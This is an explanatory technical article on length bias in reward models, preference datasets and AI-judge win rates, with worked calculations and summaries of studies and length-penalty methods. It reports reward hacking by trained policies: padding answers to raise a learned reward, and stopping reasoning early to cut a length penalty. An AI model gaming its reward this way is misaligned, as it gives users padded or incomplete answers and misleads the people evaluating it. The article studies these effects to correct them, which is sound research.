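# Removing length bias from reward models, preference objectives and win rates

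## Preference training and what it means to remove length from a reward

Developers finish training a language model partly with comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then moves the model toward answers like the winners. Public leaderboards also use such comparisons to rank finished models. Length bias is a preference in these judgments for longer answers (or, less often, shorter ones) beyond what their content justifies. A model trained on biased judgments can learn to pad its answers, and the padding can raise its rank on a leaderboard that uses such judgments. Researchers have proposed corrections for every stage, from collecting comparisons to computing the final ranking. But good answers often need to be long, so any correction that removes the effect of length from a score may also remove some of the credit for quality.

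### From a preference pair to a trained model

Preference training is one part of post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists two others: fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference training covers tasks whose results a program can't check, including most open-ended questions.

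Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale. One answer explains in 60 words that the starch recrystallizes. Another takes 140 words and adds that a refrigerator speeds up the process and a freezer nearly stops it. A rater picks the longer one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair, with the longer answer marked chosen and the shorter one rejected. The label only ranks the two answers, and Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason, so we can't tell from it whether the rater liked the advice about freezers or the 80 extra words.

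The pair then helps to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$, for prompt $x$, to

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

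where $r$ is the score. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model gives the long bread answer 2.1 and the short one 1.3, the difference of 0.8 means the long answer has a 69% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.37 if it does win. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.17, and training would raise the long answer's score relative to the short one's. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference. Any feature that helps predict the winner can be used to lower the loss. If longer answers win more often than their content alone would predict, training can lower the loss by adding a little to the score of every long answer.

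Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N: sample N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. The other is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher on average. Left alone, this process tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well, so most implementations subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy. The objective is

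$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference did. The problem has an exact solution:

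$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. If two answers have the same content but one scores 0.2 higher because of padding, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

Developers still build models this way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon whose last stage is reinforcement learning against a public Bradley-Terry reward model, on about 76,000 prompts. The team put this stage last because a policy can game a learned reward more easily than a program that checks answers, and a late start leaves less time for that. The stage was partly meant to make answers concise, because they had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly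 more useful. The team also added a length penalty, which lowers the reward of an over-long answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training included a variant of DPO.

Evaluation, like preference data, relies on comparing pairs of answers. An AI judge is a language model instructed to compare two answers, and a win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities,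 so a baseline scores 50% against itself. AI judges also supply training labels. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods contain one model's ratings of other models' answers. A judge's bias toward longer answers can therefore enter a model through its training data and then make the model look improved when it is evaluated.

### How content, length and the label are connected

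The longer bread answer gives more information, so a reader who wants to store a loaf is right to prefer it. Another 140-word answer might reach that length by restating the question, hedging, and ending with a summary. Content affects the label because raters favor correct and complete answers, and it affects length because more content takes more words. Length may also affect the label directly, as when a hurried rater mistakes a long answer for a thorough one. Only this direct effect is bias. The measured correlation between length and label combines it with the legitimate influence of content on both. Separating the two would require pairs of answers with equal content but different lengths, which ordinary preference datasets do not mark.

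Researchers draw the diagram in different ways, and how much a correction should remove depends on which one they choose. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder that affects the learned reward alongside the features people care about. *RRM* (2024) divides an answer into content and artifacts, counts length among the artifacts, and looks for a reward that depends on content alone. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, since which model wrote an answer affects its length, which in turn affects the judge's verdict. They ask what the verdict would have been at equal lengths. All three treat the influence of length as something to remove. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In their account, length contributes to true quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also tied to hedging and to sycophancy, meaning flattery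 of the user. If that is right, removing all of length's influence also removes some information about quality.

Some experimental evidence supports them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which covers matters like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and judged them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an ordinary answer repeated three times lost to the single copy, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost to ordinary ones, so this judge did not simply favor longer answers. The padding was crude and easy to notice, though, so the experiment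 does not show how the judge would treat padding that reads well, which is the kind a policy would learn to write.

Human raters show the same mixture. In all three public preference datasets that Chang and colleagues examined, chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones. In the dataset with the largest gap, chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens (the word pieces models read and write) and rejected ones 624. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted on pairs of answers, length had a weight of 0.17 in the first stage of voting and 0.39 in the second. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that the scores of reward models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. These figures don't show how much of the preference for longer answers was deserved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing the correlation, concedes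 that the right correlation may not be zero, since people often value fuller explanations and sometimes ask for them.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows what goes wrong when a correction aims at zero. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $z$ its length, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.4 because fuller answers tend to be better. Suppose the reward model has learned quality perfectly but adds a bonus for length:

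$$r = q + b\,z.$$

The obvious repair is to regress the reward on length and subtract the fitted line. The slope of that line is the covariance of $r$ and $z$, which is $0.4 + b$. Subtracting it leaves

$$r - (0.4 + b)\,z = q - 0.4\,z.$$

The regression could not separate the length bonus from the real association between length and quality, so it removed both, whatever the size of the bonus. The corrected reward now has an unintended penalty of 0.4 per standard deviation of length, so the shorter of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

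Each reward's correlation with true quality measures the damage. This correlation is $\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2}$, or 0.92, for $q - 0.4z$ and $(1 + 0.4b)/\sqrt{1 + b^2 + 0.8b}$ for the biased reward.

| Reward | Correlation with length | Correlation with quality | Correlation with quality if length varies independently of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ (perfect) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $q + 0.5z$ | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
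| $q + z$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| $q - 0.4z$ (length removed) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With a bonus of $b = 0.5$, full decorrelation slightly lowers the reward's correlation with quality, from 0.93 to 0.92. With $b = 1$, it raises the correlation from 0.84 to 0.92. The break-even point is near $b = 0.59$. If the quantities follow a normal distribution, best-of-N with a perfect reward and N = 16 picks answers about 1.77 standard deviations better than average. An imperfect reward achieves that gain multiplied by its correlation with quality, which for $b = 1$ is 1.48 before the correction and 1.62 after.

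Subtracting only $bz$ would recover $q$ exactly, but $b$ is unknown. A fitted slope of 0.9 could combine a length bonus of 0.5 with a real association of 0.4 between length and quality. It could also come entirely from the bonus, in which case subtracting the whole fitted line would be the right correction. Lengths and rewards alone can't distinguish these cases, so we need a separate measure of quality, such as whether the answers are correct.

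Overcorrection means removing so much length dependence that the score also loses quality signal, the part that tracks how good an answer is, or that short answers win when they should not. Lamparth and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that the correction subtracts too much of a feature, in which case subtracting less repairs the damage, as it would here. The second is that the feature carries real information that the reward has no other way of getting, which rescaling will not generally restore. Real reward models have not learned $q$ perfectly, so either problem can affect them.

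The calculation also doesn't specify which answers go into the regression. A request for an essay draws long answers and a request for a capital city draws short ones, and the reward model may score one group higher throughout. The pooled correlation, computed over answers to many prompts, includes such differences between prompts, while the within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt. Only the within-prompt correlation affects the policy, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the optimal policy. A correction that brings the pooled correlation to zero can therefore still leave a within-prompt correlation that pushes the policy toward longer or shorter answers.

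### What changes when a policy optimizes the reward

In the example's fixed collection of answers, length and quality rise together at a known rate. A policy in training writes new answers, and it can add words without adding content. The last column of the table covers the case where length varies independently of quality. Both biased rewards do worse there than on the fixed data. At $b = 0.5$, removing length hurt on the fixed data but now helps, raising the figure from 0.89 to 0.93. Figures from a fixed dataset understate the harm of the bias because most long answers in that dataset had useful content.

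Lamparth and colleagues work out a similar model with normally distributed features. When the reward is $q + bz$ and length and quality are independent under the reference policy, the optimal KL-regularized policy in their model raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average length by $b/\beta$, each measured in its own standard deviations. At $b = 1$, length increases as much as quality, and half of the KL divergence from the reference policy comes from the added length. *ODIN* (2024) calls verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, where reward hacking means that a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

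An overcorrected reward pushes a policy to write too little. Under $q - 0.4z$, shortening a response by one standard deviation raises the reward whenever it lowers quality by less than 0.4. The policy will drop the advice about freezers if that advice adds less to quality than its length adds to the penalty.

For this reason, a good score on a fixed test set cannot establish that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that agree on every statistic of the fixed data, including those that use the true quality of each answer, and differ only in the reference policy. After optimization, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, overcorrects in another, and shifts the policy onto a different bias in the other two, with a net gain in true quality in only one of them. Telling these outcomes apart requires optimizing a policy against the corrected reward,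 or at least running best-of-N with it, and then measuring the resulting answers for correctness, length and other biases.

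## How reward models come to favor long answers

A slight preference for longer answers in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model, and a policy trained on that reward model can end up writing twice as much. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) traced the bias through these stages. Other researchers had often noticed that answers grew longer during preference training, but they mostly blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal's team found that the growth came mainly from the reward model. Their experiments used 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date, so the measurements are only of historical interest. Newer reward models behave differently, and some give lower scores to wordy answers even when those answers are correct.

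### From the labels to the policy

The study used three sets of preference pairs, each with a different source of labels. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, which holds technical questions from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the label depended on the prompt, which might ask for something unhelpful to produce the rejected answer.

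Singhal and colleagues first checked how often the longer answer was the one labeled as preferred in each preference dataset. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight answers to each test prompt, and correlated reward with length within each group of eight. Finally, they trained a policy against each reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose.

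| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels matched by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
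| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the reward model beat a word count by only about six points. WebGPT had the weakest length skew in its labels but the strongest length correlation in its reward model, so the reward model did not just reproduce the skew at the strength it had in the labels.

The last two rows of the table address a problem with reading reward gains. Reward rose in all three runs, but a policy can raise a length-biased reward just by writing more. To separate the two, the team sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward inside each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket:

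$$\text{NRG} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{\sum_{b'} n_{b'}}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right).$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ and $\bar r_b$ is their average reward. If training only moved answers into longer buckets, the non-length gain would be zero, however much the total reward rose. On WebGPT, the non-length gain was close to zero.

The exact shares are uncertain. After training on WebGPT, few answers were as short as the old ones, so the 2% non-length share comes from the few length buckets that contained both old and new answers. The team therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong. Answers then averaged 120 tokens, the total reward gain fell to 0.20, and the non-length share was 15%. On Stack, the starting policy already wrote close to the length limit, so longer answers could add little reward, which probably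 inflated the 53%.

Answers can also improve even when the share is low. One WebGPT prompt asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the policy wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups and stopped there. Afterward, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then wrote more than a hundred words about magnetic separation and each of the other options.

### A reward for length alone

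If length explains most of the gain, perhaps a reward model isn't needed. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing it with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer reaches the target length $L$ and falls off on either side. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The rest of the training, including the KL penalty, stayed the same. Each policy was then compared with the starting policy using AlpacaFarm, in which OpenAI models simulate human annotators.

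| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal PPO with a reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO rewarded for length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length alone, without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward models on all three sets. An obvious explanation, which the paper warns about, is that the simulated judge may also favor length. If so, both kinds of training would score well for producing longer answers.

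The last row partly tests that explanation. On Stack, keeping the longest of eight ordinary answers won 57% of comparisons, so the judge may well have been rewarding length there. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest answers barely won or even lost, although they were longer than those of the policy rewarded for length alone. The team hypothesizes that the KL penalty discourages easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so the policy learns to write more descriptively instead. Consistent with this, removing the penalty made answers on WebGPT and RLCD longer, and they won less often.

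The experiment is therefore better evidence against the reward models than against the policies. A formula that ignores content matched the reward models on the evaluation researchers were using to claim progress. A win rate from a possibly biased judge can't establish whether the answers improved.

### Why length dominates what a reward model learns

The WebGPT result needs explaining because a rule that is right only 55.7% of the time predicts the labels poorly. To see which pairs the reward models were learning from, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data. After each pass, they recorded the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's for every training pair. They then averaged this margin over all passes but the first.

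Most pairs had an average margin near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart confidently. A small number had large margins, and the larger the margin, the more often the chosen answer was the longer one. When the model strongly preferred the rejected answer, that answer was also longer in the vast majority of pairs.

This suggests that the reward model learns mostly from a few easy examples. The reasons behind most labels are subtle or inconsistent, and a model that can't learn them gets little from those pairs. Length is easy to detect, and using it lowers the loss on pairs where the longer answer happens to be the preferred one. The evidence is a correlation, so it does not prove that the easy pairs cause the bias. But the bias was hard to remove by changing the data. On RLCD, balancing the pairs by length, one of several remedies in the study, left the correlation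 between length and reward at 0.62.

The direction of the bias depends on the quality being labeled. The team also trained a reward model for harmlessness on Anthropic data, and its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against that model did not make answers longer. Short answers tend to win harmlessness comparisons because a brief refusal is usually harmless.

### Whether people favor length

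Later preference data show a similar skew toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency for the answers people chose to be longer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than losing ones, and answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which preference training greatly amplified a slight skew toward length. Longer answers may be preferred partly because their content is better, so experiments that deliberately change length give stronger evidence of length bias.

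In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none.

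Long explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.50. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. So for people who can't check an answer themselves, length can make both right and wrong answers more convincing. Most of the participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and they rated answers one at a time, so the result may not apply to experts comparing pairs.

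Experts comparing pairs also respond to length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. In the original pairs, the better document was almost always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs and preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

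Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. If $Q$ is the part of the excellent document's advantage that has nothing to do with length and $L$ is the part that does, and reversing the lengths only flips the sign of $L$, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length. Some of $L$ may also reflect more useful analysis in the longer versions rather than bias. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, because in the original pairs they did not clearly choose the better document more often as the length gap grew.

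AI judges, which now produce many of the labels, often favor long answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares such judges with human annotators, found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them by about 2 points less. When the annotators called a pair a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Because the annotators saw no difference in quality in these pairs, better content is a less likely explanation for the judges' preference.

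### Measuring length dependence

The correlation between reward and length can have one sign across all prompts pooled together and the opposite sign within each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| What caused the French Revolution? | 210, 220, 230 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

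Across all six answers, the correlation between length and reward is +0.97, because the essay answers are both longer and higher scoring. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so best-of-3 would pick the shortest answer both times. Subtracting the line fitted to all six answers would make the reward favor short answers even more. That line rises by about 0.01 per word, while reward within each prompt falls by 0.02 per word, so the correction would steepen the fall to 0.03.

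Real reward models show the same disagreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI that they call AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its scores had a pooled correlation with length of +0.37 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but an average within-prompt correlation of −0.06 on prompts from AlpacaEval. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts differ and the first figure is a rank correlation. Still, someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the model strongly favored long answers, and would probably try to correct it in the wrong direction.

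A third measure uses preference pairs with known labels and splits accuracy by which answer is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer shorter}}.$$

A rule that always chooses the longer answer scores 100% when the better answer is longer and 0% when it is shorter, for a bias of +100 points. A perfect judge has a bias of zero, and so does random guessing. Overall accuracy can hide a large gap between the two groups. A reward model that is right 90% of the time on the first group and 50% on the second would have a respectable overall accuracy of 72% on data with WebGPT's mix of pairs.

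Reporting both accuracies also shows when a correction has only moved errors from one group to the other. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two existing length corrections often did this, raising accuracy where length had been misleading and lowering it where length had helped.

Split accuracy could show a positive gap even for an imperfect reward model with no length bias. Where longer answers tend to be better, the pairs in which the longer answer wins also tend to have bigger differences in quality, which makes them easier to judge. A cleaner test holds the content fixed and changes only the length.

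### Correct but wordy answers

Fein and colleagues built such a test from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Math suits this test because a program can check the final answer, and a solution can grow much longer and still be correct. For each problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a solution 100 times, then drew one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and context but the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

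For each problem, each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct solution and, separately, with the verbose correct one. If length had no effect, the correct solution would win equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
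| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023 has the length bias that Singhal et al. described. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its score of 83.7% probably comes from favoring longer text, and a padded wrong solution might have scored just as well.

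The four newer models can judge correctness much better, but verbosity makes them less accurate. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution in 18.8% of the concise comparisons and 43.8% of the verbose ones. Training a policy with this reward model could encourage short solutions, even if they were correct less often.

Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model with and without the curation. The rewrites may also differ from the originals in more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model that expands a finished solution to nearly three times its length may write clumsily or add a mistake. A reward model could reasonably lower the score for that, though it's harder to justify lowering it so much that a wrong answer scores higher.

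The within-prompt correlation would not have revealed the problem. When the same researchers sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each GSM8K problem from a smaller model, the average within-prompt correlation was between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four newer reward models and +0.30 for DeBERTa. By that measure, the newer models look almost free of length bias on math. But ordinary samples presumably contain little of the deliberate elaboration in the rewrites, so the correlation is weak evidence of how a reward model will treat such elaboration.

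### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a second test of correctness against style, produces different results for some of the same models. It pairs each of 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, math and code with a correct and an incorrect answer. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model couldn't pick the correct answer just by favoring the stronger author. The errors in the chat answers can be as small as one word. In one example, the correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect version changes "superposition" to "entanglement." One reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. It scored the incorrect sentence 4.66 after a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics was added.

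Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is measured on the three comparisons where the styles match, Easy accuracy on the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy on the three where the incorrect answer does. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy is therefore much like split accuracy, except that it reflects formatting as well as length.

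In 2024 the model with the best average, an earlier Skywork reward model, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, so in those fields it usually preferred an elaborate wrong answer to a plainer correct one. But SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model trained with DPO, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests that it preferred plainer answers.

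Liu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts the quality of policies trained against a reward model. Across several math, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), but this is weak evidence at best because they tested only four reward models.

Newer reward models do much better on Hard, though not all of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for three of the models in the GSM8K test:

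| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |

A version of the first model trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5% on Hard. But training on ordinary data can still easily produce the old bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an unmodified earlier public Skywork dataset, and the model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

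The three models in the table thus favor elaborate answers on RM-Bench but penalize verbose ones on GSM8K. Formatting and the mix of subjects may explain part of this difference, since only part of RM-Bench is math. The long answers were also produced differently. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the detailed answer first and then summarized it, so the concise version had lost some content. In the GSM8K test, a weaker model stretched a concise solution. A reward model could favor a full answer over its summary and still dislike a padded one, much as the GPT-4 judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments preferred detailed answers but rejected repetition. A single bonus or penalty per word would be wrong for such a model in one of the two cases.

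## Penalizing length during reinforcement learning

A developer with a length-biased reward model can keep it and subtract a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. This needs no new comparisons. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because padding still increases the reward if the penalty is too small, and the policy leaves out things the reader needs if it is too large.

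### Forms of length penalty

The simplest penalty is a constant cost per token:

$$R' = R - \alpha L.$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Some reward models' scores vary more widely than others', so a penalty that barely affects one model's scores could overwhelm another's.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues tied the price to that spread:

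$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{L}{N}\right)s.$$

The factor $s$ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in each training batch. $N$ is a reference length set near the starting policy's average: 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. An answer of $N$ tokens keeps its score, an answer twice as long loses $s$, and an answer shorter than $N$ gains less than $s$. The adjusted reward expands to $R + s - (s/N)L$. The added $s$ is the same for every answer, so this is still a constant penalty per token, with $\alpha = s/N$.

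The ratio $s/N$ may not match the size of the bias. To remove the linear correlation exactly, $\alpha$ would have to equal the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that this covariance can change throughout training because the policy's answers change. They therefore kept $\alpha$ constant and tuned it by trial, with values between 0.000001 and 0.001.

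Other penalties start only past a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare several formulas, including one from DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models:

$$S(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le T - C \\ \dfrac{T - C - L}{C} & T - C < L \le T \\ -1 & L > T. \end{cases}$$

The trainer multiplies $S$ by a chosen strength and adds it to the reward. With $T = 4{,}000$ and $C = 1{,}000$, there is no penalty up to 3,000 tokens, and then the penalty rises steadily to its maximum at 4,000. This protects answers of ordinary length, but it doesn't discourage padding below 3,000 tokens. The penalty is flat beyond 4,000, so cutting an answer from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 doesn't reduce it.

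### How a constant price can reverse a ranking

Suppose one user asks how to change a flat tire. A full, correct answer takes 200 tokens, and a 60-token answer leaves out where to place the jack. Another user asks which way to turn a wheel nut to loosen it. A plain answer takes 30 tokens, and a padded one takes 60 and scores 0.2 higher because of length bias.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | With α = 0.005 | With α = 0.006 | With α = 0.007 |
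|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tire, full | 200 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tire, incomplete | 60 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Nut, plain | 30 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Nut, padded | 60 | 1.7 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.28 |

The full tire answer scores 0.8 higher than the incomplete one but uses 140 more tokens, so it loses once the penalty per token exceeds 0.8/140, or about 0.0057. The padded nut answer scores 0.2 higher than the shorter one and uses 30 more tokens, so it wins until the penalty exceeds 0.2/30, or about 0.0067. No single penalty ranks both pairs correctly, and any penalty between those two values ranks both incorrectly.

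*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same difficulty for reasoning models. Problems need different amounts of reasoning, so there may be no single length penalty that suits them all, and a model may reduce its penalty by stopping before it has solved the problem.

### Interventions during PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to limit length during PPO. One was the penalty with $N$ and $s$ above. Another, reward scaling, subtracts a running mean from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, as described earlier. Finally, they omitted long outputs by replacing any answer more than 24 tokens over $N$ with a random answer from the same batch, so that training never reinforced the long answer.

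The table gives average length in tokens and how often AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the result to the answers from standard PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
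| Long outputs omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

Reward scaling worked best on WebGPT. It shortened answers by about 100 tokens, and the win rate fell by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, so the extra length had little effect on the simulated annotators' preferences. On Stack it shortened answers by only 8 tokens and still lost significantly, and on RLCD it lost most of the improvement from training.

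Reward scaling has no term for length, but dividing the reward by $s$ while leaving the KL coefficient alone has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying that coefficient by $s$. If $s$ is above 1, scaling is therefore equivalent to a stronger KL penalty, which could explain its effect on WebGPT. There, the runs with reward scaling and with a higher KL coefficient ended with similar lengths and almost the same reward. But a KL penalty limits every kind of change, including improvements, and doesn't necessarily limit length. On RLCD, the stronger penalty produced slightly longer answers than standard PPO.

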